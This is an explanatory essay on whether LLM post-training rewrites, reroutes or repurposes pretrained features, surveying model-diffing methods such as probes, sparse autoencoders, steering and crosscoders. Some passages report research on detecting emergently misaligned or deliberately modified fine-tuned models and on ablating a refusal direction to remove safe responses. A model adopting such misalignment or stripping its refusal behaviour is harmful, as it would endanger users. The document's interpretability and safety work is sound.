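# Whether post-training repurposes pretrained features or only reroutes their readout

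## What is the difference between repurposing a feature and rerouting its readout?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict a vast body of text. In post-training, which covers everything after that, developers adjust it using demonstrations of good answers, judgements about which of two answers people prefer, or problems whose answers a program can check. Post-training turns a predictor of web pages into a model that answers questions, declines some requests and works through mathematical problems step by step. It uses very little data compared with pretraining.

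A natural explanation for that disproportion is that pretraining has already built most of the network's internal machinery, and post-training mostly changes what the network does with it. Many experiments support some version of this explanation, but others find machinery that is new or altered. Even where the old machinery plainly survives, we can ask whether its role has changed. Suppose pretraining produced an internal state that responds to mistakes in an argument, and post-training then connected that state to a new behaviour. Has the state taken on a new role, or does it play the same role as before in producing a different behaviour? Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of neural networks, usually treat this as a question about mechanism. Philosophers who work on representation would treat it as a question about function, and the two questions can have different answers.

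### Features and readout

When a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual picture, in which a layer's n units define an n-dimensional space and its activations at any moment are a point in that space. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the most relevant space is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream is a long vector that the network carries from the first layer to the last for each token position. Each layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of the vector as its input, and "writes" to the stream by adding its result back in.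 At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and whatever the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials gives the probabilities.

A feature is a direction or pattern in these activations that responds to some property of the input and can affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), likewise requires that a feature's activation predict a concept and be causally relevant to the concept's presence or expression. In the simplest case, the feature is a direction φ, and its strength in an activation vector h is the projection of h onto φ. Researchers can add a multiple of φ to h and see how the text changes. A direction that correlates perfectly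 with French but doesn't affect anything the network computes afterwards fails the survey's second requirement.

Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts lie along directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Steering along single directions works for many concepts, but researchers have also found features spread over several interacting subspaces. Networks may also hold far more features than they have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). Feature directions would then be at best nearly perpendicular, so a layer that picks up one feature would also pick up traces of others.

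Readout is everything downstream that uses a feature for further computation or output. Elhage and colleagues measure it from the weights by multiplying the output matrix of an earlier layer by the input matrix of a later one. The product shows how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced one such connection, in which earlier layers write features into a few dimensions of the residual stream and later layers read them there to suppress particular items in the context. Many downstream components can read the same feature, and training can strengthen one of these connections without changing the others.

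A direction in the residual stream has meaning only through the components that write to it and read from it. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. We can still ask whether a direction survived post-training because the post-trained network started as a copy of the pretrained one, so the two share coordinates, unlike two networks trained separately.

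### What each training stage rewards

Pretraining minimizes a single loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the actual next token at each position in the text. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers this loss. An internal state that helps with prediction tends to persist, whether or not it is useful for anything else.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps that loss but trains the model to imitate a much narrower kind of writing. Developers assemble pairs of prompts and good responses, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the stage as next-token prediction on these pairs to teach the model to follow instructions and format its answers well.

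Preference tuning trains a model using comparisons between responses. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps: train a model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Fitting the reward model usually assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the third step as maximising the expected score minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from a reference model's. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large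 Language Models* (2024) says this penalty is meant to preserve information from the earlier phases. The penalty depends on outputs and does not directly limit changes to internal activations, so the objective alone does not show whether features survive training.

The human feedback used in this stage can be indirect. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model and gathered no new human labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. It takes pairs of preferred and rejected responses and adjusts the language model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, again with a constraint that keeps the model near its starting point.

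Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with a program instead of a learned reward model. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program compares the answer with the known solution. In *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the RLVR reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. *WildTrace* (2026) outlines a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same question and credits each one according to how its reward compares with the others. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used checkable rewards for its coding model because noise in a learned reward model could have overwhelmed the training signal. When only the final answer counts, a solution can earn full reward despite two errors that cancel, or none because of a single slip in the last line of an otherwise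 flawless argument.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report the training stages of a fully open model in order: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected data, a shorter stage on long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the larger of their two model sizes, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings. The gap is wider in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. For SmolLM3, another open model, it gives 37.5 billion tokens of post-training and 8 trillion of pretraining, a ratio of less than 0.5%.

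These numbers make the training phases look more distinct than they are. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. They also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. Stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ran SFT, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on the best outputs of the resulting model, then reinforcement learning again. A small token count also doesn't prove a small internal change, so whether a given case of post-training is shallow, in the sense that it changes the weights little compared with pretraining, has to be measured.

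### Content and function

The content of a state is what it represents, which determines when the state is correct or mistaken. A belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why a list of a state's causes cannot determine its content. Suppose a state represented whatever causes it. If Joan glimpsed a small fox and believed that a cat was there, small foxes would be among the causes of that belief. Its content would then be "a cat or a small fox", and Joan would not be mistaken. The same reasoning would make every other error correct. Reading a feature's content directly from the inputs that activate it has the same problem, because any input that activates the feature by mistake would count as part of its content.

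Functions offer a solution, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. On the dominant account, the selected-effects function of a trait is the past effect that explains why the trait was kept or spread. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but there are still hearts because pumping helped their past owners survive, so pumping is their function and the noise is a by-product. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function. Many philosophers hold that learning, as well as natural selection, can select for effects in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training a language model is such a selection process, which stabilises internal states for what they contribute to the objective.

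Teleosemantics is a family of theories that joins the two ideas by holding that the content of a state depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. The standard example is a frog. Its visual system, the producer, generates a signal when something small, dark and moving goes by, and its prey-catching mechanism, the consumer, responds by darting out the tongue. Ruth Millikan takes the content to be "frog food here", because the tongue-darting helped ancestral frogs only when food was there. Karen Neander takes it to be "something small, dark and moving here", because that is all the visual system could ever respond to. If the frog snaps at a moving lead pellet, its signal is wrong on Millikan's reading and right on Neander's, even though the frog's nerves are in the same state on both.

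For most of these theories, use matters in some way. Williams considers resemblances between a network's internal geometry and the world, such as the way activations for colour words mirror the relations among colours. He argues that such resemblances are easy to find, and that they ground content only if the system uses them in a way that explains its success at a task. If he is right, readout is part of what gives a feature its content, so changing the readout may also change the content.

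### Three kinds of change

A feature's strength is a function of the input, a = f(x), and its downstream effects are a function of that strength, g(a). Repurposing changes f, so that different inputs activate the feature, or changes the direction that encodes it. Rerouting changes g but leaves f the same. Both are claims about mechanism, which researchers can in principle test by comparing the network before and after post-training.

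Repurposing changes what a feature is for. On a selected-effects account, what a feature is for depends on why training kept it or strengthened its connections. Comparing two sets of weights is not enough to establish this, because one also has to know what the training rewarded and whether the feature's new effect helped to obtain that reward. A claim of repurposing is of a different type from the other two claims, so it does not compete with them. A feature can be both rerouted and repurposed. It can also be rerouted and keep its old function, for instance if a downstream weight drifts as a side effect of learning something unrelated. A feature could even be repurposed without any change in mechanism, if training starts to preserve it for a new reason. Philosophers have argued about similar cases in biology, such as penguin flippers, which no longer have the function of flight although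 selection for flight shaped the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors.

The amount of training also doesn't show whether a feature has been repurposed. The philosopher Grindrod found it odd that a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning could determine whether a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this confuses two questions, because fine-tuning may add little to what a model can do and still introduce a new standard of correctness for its states, such as factual accuracy. Their reply works if training selects in the relevant sense, which is open to dispute, but they are right that the size of a change in ability doesn't determine whether a new standard applies.

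Interpretability papers often use the word "repurposed" for what is strictly rerouting. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) do so in the title of *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model breaks off, often with the word "Wait", to try another approach. They computed a direction from a base model's activations. Adding it to the activations of a reasoning model finetuned from that base model increased backtracking, but adding it to the base model's own activations did not. The direction therefore exists in both models but leads to backtracking in only one, which is good evidence that its readout changed. The experiment doesn't show what function the direction had in the base model, or whether that function has changed.

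### An invented example

A simple, made-up example makes the differences exact. A feature has strength a = 1 right after an error in reasoning and a = 0 otherwise. The logit of the token "Wait" is w × a, where the weight w is the feature's readout. The only other possible token continues the argument and always has logit 1. The probability of "Wait" is then e^(wa) / (e^(wa) + e).

With no error, the exponent is zero and the probability of "Wait" is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. In the pretrained network w = 0.1, so an error raises the probability only to 0.29, and someone reading the output would hardly notice that the network detects errors. If post-training raises w to 3, the probability after an error rises to 0.88, while the probability without one stays at 0.27. This is pure rerouting, because the same events activate the feature as before and only its effect has grown.

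Contrast a change that leaves w alone and makes a respond to long steps instead of errors. This is rewriting. Training could of course do both:

| Network (invented) | What makes a = 1 | w | "Wait" after a short, faulty step | "Wait" after a long, sound step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | an error | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Rerouted | an error | 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Rewritten | a long step | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
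| Rewritten and rerouted | a long step | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

After a step that is both long and faulty, the second and fourth networks give "Wait" the same probability, 0.88. If most errors happen in long steps, the two networks will produce similar transcripts, even though one detects errors and the other detects length. Telling them apart requires either testing inputs that separate length from error or examining the networks' internals. Real networks are also less direct than the toy. The direction that Ward and colleagues found in the base model does not raise the logit of "Wait" directly but acts through later layers.

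Whether the rerouted feature is also repurposed depends on how w came to be 3. Suppose it got there through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. When the model samples "Wait", the simplest learning rule changes w in proportion to the credit for that attempt times a(1 − p), where p was the probability of "Wait". If the model carries on instead, the factor is −ap. Both factors are zero when a = 0, so w can change only just after an error. It rises when going back at such a moment tends to earn more credit than carrying on. A selected-effects theorist looks for this kind of history, in which the connection is strong today because prompting a second look after errors led to right answers during training.

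This history explains how strong the connection is, but not why the feature exists, which pretraining explains. The feature may have survived pretraining because it helped predict the corrections that people post under a bad argument. Anyone who claims that the feature has a new function must show that selection on the readout extends to the feature itself.

Whether rerouting changes a feature's function matters because function determines when the feature is wrong. For example, a model with a rerouted error feature might miscopy a number in a line it never uses again, which activates the feature. If the feature still means "there is an error in this step", it is correct. If reasoning training has tied its content to its new use, so that it now means something like "going back here would prevent a wrong answer", it is wrong, because the miscopied number doesn't affect the answer.

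The same problem arises for the rewritten network, whose feature becomes active after a long but sound step. If the feature still has the function of registering errors, it is a broken error detector that has misfired, much as a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand. But if later training has selected it for registering length, it is working properly.

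## How can one tell whether a feature changed or only its use?

To distinguish the invented example's rerouted network from the one whose features training also rewrote, one has to compare the internals of the pretrained and tuned models, which is called model diffing. Each available tool tests only part of the path from input to feature to output, so a finding about one part can leave questions about the others unanswered.

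### From the input to the feature

The quickest test is the cosine similarity of activations. A researcher runs the same text through the base and tuned models, takes the activation vector at the same layer and token from each, and divides their dot product by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This measures the combined effect of everything up to that layer and doesn't isolate any single feature. Even a high cosine leaves room for many small features to appear, vanish or change strength. At 0.96, for example, the part of the tuned vector that is perpendicular to the base vector has 28% of the tuned vector's length (√(1 − 0.96²)).

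An average cosine also hides the tokens whose representations changed most. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared six base models with their chat versions on pretraining-style text. The cosine was below 0.9 for about 13% of tokens in early layers, 17% in middle layers and 13% in late layers.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict one property of the input from a model's activations, such as whether the last step contains an error. A researcher can train a probe on the base model, freeze it and apply it to the tuned model. If it still works, the tuned model still encodes the property along roughly the same direction. If it fails, a new probe trained on the tuned model can show whether the information has moved or disappeared. Neither probe tests readout, because a probe can succeed on a direction that nothing downstream uses.

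A base model and its tuned descendant share coordinates, so the probe needs no adjustment. To compare models of different sizes, which don't share coordinates, the researcher must first map one residual stream to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) transfers features effectively and with little compute.

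A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extends the test to thousands of directions at once. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector from a few entries, called latents, in a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for each latent and sets most strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining latent's direction by its strength and adds the results. Researchers treat latents as candidate features, although two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting weights will learn partly different dictionaries.

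To test whether features transfer, researchers train an autoencoder on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned one. They then measure how well it rebuilds the tuned model's activations, or how much the model's prediction loss rises when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used one such autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and measured an added loss of 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) ran a similar test on 1,024 responses from the 9B chat model. Autoencoders trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly more than those trained on the chat model. The paper tentatively attributes this to fine-tuning mostly re-weighting old features and adding some chat-specific ones that matter less for predicting the next token.

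An autoencoder trained on a base model can fail to transfer to the late layers of the tuned model. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many passes instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers tested, the autoencoder trained on the base model did about as well in the instruction-tuned model as one trained on that model. At layer 27, the deepest, it raised the loss much more.

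Successful transfer shows that the old directions are still enough to rebuild the tuned model's activations, but not that each latent still responds to the same inputs. Galichin and colleagues found that many latents do not. Their base-trained autoencoders left about 5% more variance unexplained when the text changed from web pages to chats, and only another 2–3% when the model changed as well. Yet on the tokens whose cosine had fallen below 0.9, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of the 100 latents active on each token (an overlap score of 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets).

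### From the feature to the output

Steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations, tests the path from feature to output, because the researcher sets the feature's strength directly, whatever the input. Researchers can compare two models' readouts by adding the same direction to both. When Ward and colleagues did this, backtracking increased only in the reasoning model.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow data such as risky financial advice. They extracted a direction for the misbehaviour and added it to the original models, which then gave misaligned answers too. The original models could already turn the direction into bad behaviour but normally did not activate it, so fine-tuning had probably changed what activates it. This kind of steering is limited as evidence, because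 a large added vector can put a model into a state that no text would produce, where the readout may behave differently than it normally does.

The last of these tools swaps activations between models. A researcher runs a text through both models, copies the base model's activation at some layer into the chat model, and lets the chat model's remaining layers finish the computation. If the output matches the chat model's usual output, the changes that matter for this text are in the layers after the swap. If it doesn't, some of them are before the swap.

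Researchers can also swap whole layers. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B one by one with those of the chat version. The hybrid followed instructions with half of its layers replaced. When asked who had trained it, it answered at early stages that it was ChatGPT from OpenAI, and it named Gemma and Google only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. They guess that the chat layers supplied the information that the speaker was a chatbot, and the remaining base layers identified it as the chatbot most common in the pretraining data.

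For the invented networks of the previous section, the tests would give these results:

| Test | Rerouted | Rewritten | Rewritten and rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probe carried over from the pretrained network | still responds to errors | responds to long steps | responds to long steps |
| "Wait" after a short, sound step, with the feature added by steering | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| "Wait" after a short, faulty step | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
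| The same, with the pretrained network's activation swapped in | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

Probing gives the same result for the last two networks, and steering gives the same result for the first and third, but using both tests distinguishes all three. Swapping activations has no effect in the rerouted network because the new activation is identical to the one it replaces.

### The crosscoder

Probes and steering require a researcher to pick a feature in advance, and an autoencoder trained on the base model has no entry for anything that only the tuned model represents. A crosscoder avoids both problems by learning one dictionary from both models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) presented the method as preliminary work. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on more than two models, such as a base model and two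 models tuned from it, one with supervised learning and one with reinforcement learning.

Let h_B and h_C be the activations of the base and chat models at the same layer and token. A shared encoder computes one strength for each latent j from both vectors:

a_j = ReLU(p_j · h_B + q_j · h_C + b_j)

Here p_j and q_j are learned vectors, b_j is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model has its own decoder, with direction u_j for the base model and v_j for the chat model, and its own constant vector c:

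ĥ_B = Σ_j a_j u_j + c_B  and  ĥ_C = Σ_j a_j v_j + c_C

Training minimises the errors of the two reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps the code sparse:

loss = ½‖h_B − ĥ_B‖ + ½‖h_C − ĥ_C‖ + μ Σ_j a_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖)

The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each latent's strength and to the lengths of its two directions. μ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy.

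If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction u_j has no work to do and should shrink towards zero. The normalised relative norm measures this:

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖v_j‖ − ‖u_j‖) / max(‖u_j‖, ‖v_j‖))

The relative norm difference compares the lengths of a latent's decoder directions for the base and chat models. It is 0.5 when the two directions are equally long, 1 when the base direction has zero length, and 0 when the chat direction does. Researchers usually call a latent "chat-only" above 0.9, where the base direction is less than a fifth as long as the chat direction, and "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6.

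The crosscoder covers the path up to the feature and the direction that encodes it, but nothing downstream, so a feature that post-training has only rerouted will look shared. The crosscoder also uses one strength for each latent across both models, so it cannot directly record that a latent is active on different inputs in each.

### Shared features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The relative norm marked 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of these were artifacts of the L1 penalty, not features that chat training had created.

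The penalty can be misleading in two ways, the first of which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. It can occur when both models represent a concept but the base model does so more weakly. Crosscoder training may then shrink the short base direction to zero, because doing so lowers the penalty and reduces accuracy only slightly. The concept is still present in the base model's activations, but in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

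The second, latent decoupling, can occur because the loss does not favor one shared latent over two separate ones. If both models encode a concept with a direction of length 1 and a strength of 1, a shared latent incurs a sparsity penalty of μ(1 + 1) = 2μ. Two separate latents, one base-only and one chat-only, incur μ(1 + 0) + μ(0 + 1), which is also 2μ, and the reconstructions are identical. If training produces two latents, the single concept appears in the relative norms as one feature lost and another gained.

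Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of this kind, in which a chat-only and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so not all of the pairs were pure artefacts. This suggests that the models encode some concepts in the same way but use them on different text.

To detect both problems, they developed latent scaling. It takes a chat-only latent and asks how large a multiple of it would best explain some target vector y(x) in one of the models, by choosing β to minimise Σ_x ‖β a(x) v − y(x)‖². The answer has a closed form:

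β = Σ_x a(x) (v · y(x)) / (‖v‖² Σ_x a(x)²)

The test is to divide β for the base model by β for the chat model. The ratio should be near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. When the target is what the crosscoder leaves unexplained without that latent, a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. When the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction, a high ratio indicates decoupling, because other latents must be supplying the same direction in the base model. In the L1 crosscoder, the ratio for the unexplained part reached about 0.5 for some chat-only latents, and the ratio for the reconstruction often fell in the range typical of shared latents.

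Their remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, this rule keeps the n × k latents with the largest scaled strengths a_j(‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖) and sets the rest to zero. Nothing now charges for the length of a direction, so a weak base direction has no reason to disappear. Splitting a concept in two also has a price, because it uses two of the limited places where one would do. With k = 100 and the same number of latents as before, the counts changed sharply:

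| Type of latent | Relative norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The 134 chat-only latents are less than 0.2% of the dictionary, and most of them passed the latent-scaling tests. But the count depends on the threshold. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder, BatchTopK had more that were truly chat-specific than L1 did, so some of these must score below 0.9. The same difference between the two methods appeared in two Llama models.

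BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, will be selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. A feature that is really new to the chat model but has a modest effect may therefore never be selected. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no increase in truly chat-specific latents.

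### The latents that remained

Most of the surviving chat-only latents clearly relate to a chatbot's work. Several concern refusal, with separate latents for requests for harmful instructions, stereotypes about race and gender, and the moment after the model has declined. Others respond to false statements by the user, jokes, requests for a summary or paraphrase, the requested answer length, and questions that the model lacks the information to answer. One has a strength of 57 when the user asks the model "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Adding the harmful-instructions latent to a question about making cheese made the chat model refuse at first, citing safety precautions, and then give some general information.

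To test how much such latents contribute to behaviour, Minder and colleagues put the base model's layer-13 activation into the chat model and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. They then added latents to that activation. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, adding the top half reduced the divergence by 50% over the first few tokens of a response, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by relative norm didn't predict which latents would reduce the divergence most.

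Adding the crosscoder's entire reconstruction closed 78% of the gap for those early tokens and 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, adding the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The crosscoder therefore misses a large share of what makes the chat model behave differently, and 134 is a poor estimate of everything that chat training added. Dumas and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations, and it closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

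Even a latent that passes every test may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that has become active on different inputs. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because about 40% of the chat-only latents in their data were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Ordinary pretraining text rarely contains these markers. For example, a base model may well detect a false statement at the end of the sentence that makes it. If chat training makes the same detector active at the marker where the reply begins, the crosscoder can produce a chat-only latent even though training has rewritten an old feature to respond at a new place.

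### Finding small changes

Other variants address the concern that crosscoders may miss differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that in an ordinary crosscoder, the length of a latent's direction in either model almost never reaches exactly zero, so "exclusive" latents are only the most extreme ones. Its alternative reserves some latents for each model and fixes their direction in the other model at zero. This guarantees space for differences, but because the zero is set by design, it is not evidence that the other model lacks the feature. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents also tend to be active very often and on unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret.

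The differences are especially small after narrow fine-tuning. A model that has learned one false fact about baking is otherwise almost unchanged, so a dictionary can reconstruct both models' activations well without representing the change. Kassem and colleagues modified the crosscoder for such cases. They set aside 20% of the latents as shared and gave the other 80% a lower limit on how many could be active at once. They added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, ‖(h_C − h_B) − Σ_j a_j (v_j − u_j)‖², where h_C now comes from the fine-tuned model. The sum runs over only the non-shared latents, so shared latents cannot absorb the difference. They also trained the crosscoder partly on each model's responses to ordinary prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect.

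They tested the method on ten models with known modifications, including false beliefs, a secret word and broad misalignment. It found a latent that steered the relevant behaviour in all ten, while the next best crosscoder did so in six. When they compared two identical copies of a Llama model, every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method does not find differences where there are none. A harder control would be a model fine-tuned on harmless, varied text, whose activations would shift without any particular behaviour to find. The results were weaker for a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Adding the latent to the base model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

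### Stable activations, unstable latents

Cosine similarity and a frozen dictionary can disagree. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks. Three of the tasks used 2,000 examples each: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving mathematics problems (GSM8K), and refusing harmful requests. The fourth used 50 examples of calling software tools. Chopra then ran held-out text through the model before and after tuning, and compared the two runs on raw activations and on the latents of a frozen sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 entries.

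| Task | Raw cosine, layer 22 | Latent cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Earlier layers changed less. After tuning on MultiNLI, the raw cosine at layer 7 was 0.996 and the latent cosine 0.874. Chopra concludes that meaning drifted substantially even though the raw activations stayed stable. On this reading, fine-tuning changed what some features respond to while leaving the overall geometry almost intact.

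The same numbers could also come from many small threshold crossings. This autoencoder sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and fine-tuning lowers the input from 1.02 to 0.98. The latent then falls from 1.02 to 0, so a 4% drop in its input turns it off completely. If all active latents were equally strong and their number stayed the same, a cosine of 0.557 would mean that 44% of them had been replaced. Each replacement could result from crossings this small, in features that still track the same properties.

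Chopra's other analyses do not decide between the readings. The autoencoder was frozen, so the latents can only have changed because the model's activations did, but those activations could have shifted a little or a lot. The steady fall in latent cosine during training also fits both readings. Chopra also shifted the original activations along the main directions of change and counted how many latents switched on or off, but this count treats a latent that barely crosses its threshold the same as one that changes completely.

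Surprisingly, the count found that code-related features were the largest group affected at layer 22 by MultiNLI, a task with no code in it, making up four features out of ten. Chopra suggests that fine-tuning reuses code features as general scaffolding, but scattered near-threshold changes could also affect features unrelated to the task. The classification also depends on the dictionary. For tool calling, the share of affected features with no apparent connection to any assistant skill fell from 42.5% with the smallest autoencoder to 12% with the largest.

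A control using random shifts of the same size could separate the two readings. If those shifts lowered the latent cosine just as far, the fall to 0.557 would be little evidence that the latents' meaning changed. One could also compare each latent's input to the threshold before and after post-training, or check whether the same texts still activate it most strongly.

Galichin and colleagues offer better evidence that some changes in activation are more than noise. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 base-trained latents whose activation increased most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five latents appeared on both lists. They then combined each list into a single direction that approximated the chat model's known refusal direction. Removing the chat list's direction during generation cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests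 from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base list's direction cut it only to about 70%. The chat model therefore distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones using latents that the base model didn't use for this purpose, and these latents had large effects on what it wrote.

Part of that contrast may arise because the two lists reflect different token positions as well as different models. The chat activations came from the last template token before the reply, and the base activations came from a line break. The threshold could also explain the low overlap in active latents that Galichin and colleagues found on ordinary text, since a latent ranked 100th counts as active and one ranked 101st does not. The refusal experiment makes it likely that activations really changed for one behaviour, but it does not justify treating Chopra's 0.557 as a general measure of how much meaning has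 drifted.

Chopra's experiment also starts too late to show what post-training does to pretrained features. The paper's "base" model was Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned, and the autoencoder's dictionary came from that same model. The figures therefore describe what 2,000 further examples do to an already post-trained model. If the earlier tuning had rewritten a pretrained feature, the rewritten version would count as the original.

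### Why none of these tools reveals a function

*Feature Drift* has "repurposes" in its subtitle, but it measures a change in when features are active, which is rewriting. None of these tools can detect repurposing. Suppose there are three copies of the rerouted network from the invented example, with identical weights. In the first, reinforcement learning raised w to 3 because going back after an error led to more correct answers. In the second, w rose to 3 because the model was imitating demonstrations in which "Wait" often followed an error. In the third, a researcher set w to 3 by hand. Cosine similarity, probes, autoencoders, steering, swapping and crosscoders would give the same results for all three copies, because they depend only on the weights and the input.

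On a selected-effects account, the first two connections still differ in function. Training did not select the third, so any function it has must come from elsewhere, such as the researcher's intentions. Steering comes closest to answering the question because it shows what a feature does, but it does not show which of those effects training selected. Finding that out would require the rewards or demonstrations and a series of models saved during training. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues developed a method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* that could help compare the saved models. They fine-tune the dictionary along with the model and track how the dictionary's features change. A more direct test would be to repeat the training while blocking the feature's effect on "Wait" and see whether the connection still grows.

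## Why might fine-tuning on demonstrations and preferences leave features in place, and does it?

If a pretrained network already comes close to the wanted output, fine-tuning needs to change its weights only slightly, and most features could survive. Two theoretical results from 2022 formalize this idea. One explains why features might stay fixed during fine-tuning, and the other shows that fine-tuning can damage even perfect features.

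### Fine-tuning as a new linear readout

Let f(ξ; θ) be one output of a network with weights θ on an input ξ, such as the logit of a particular answer. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from their pretrained values θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the result:

f(ξ; θ) ≈ f(ξ; θ₀) + ∇f(ξ; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

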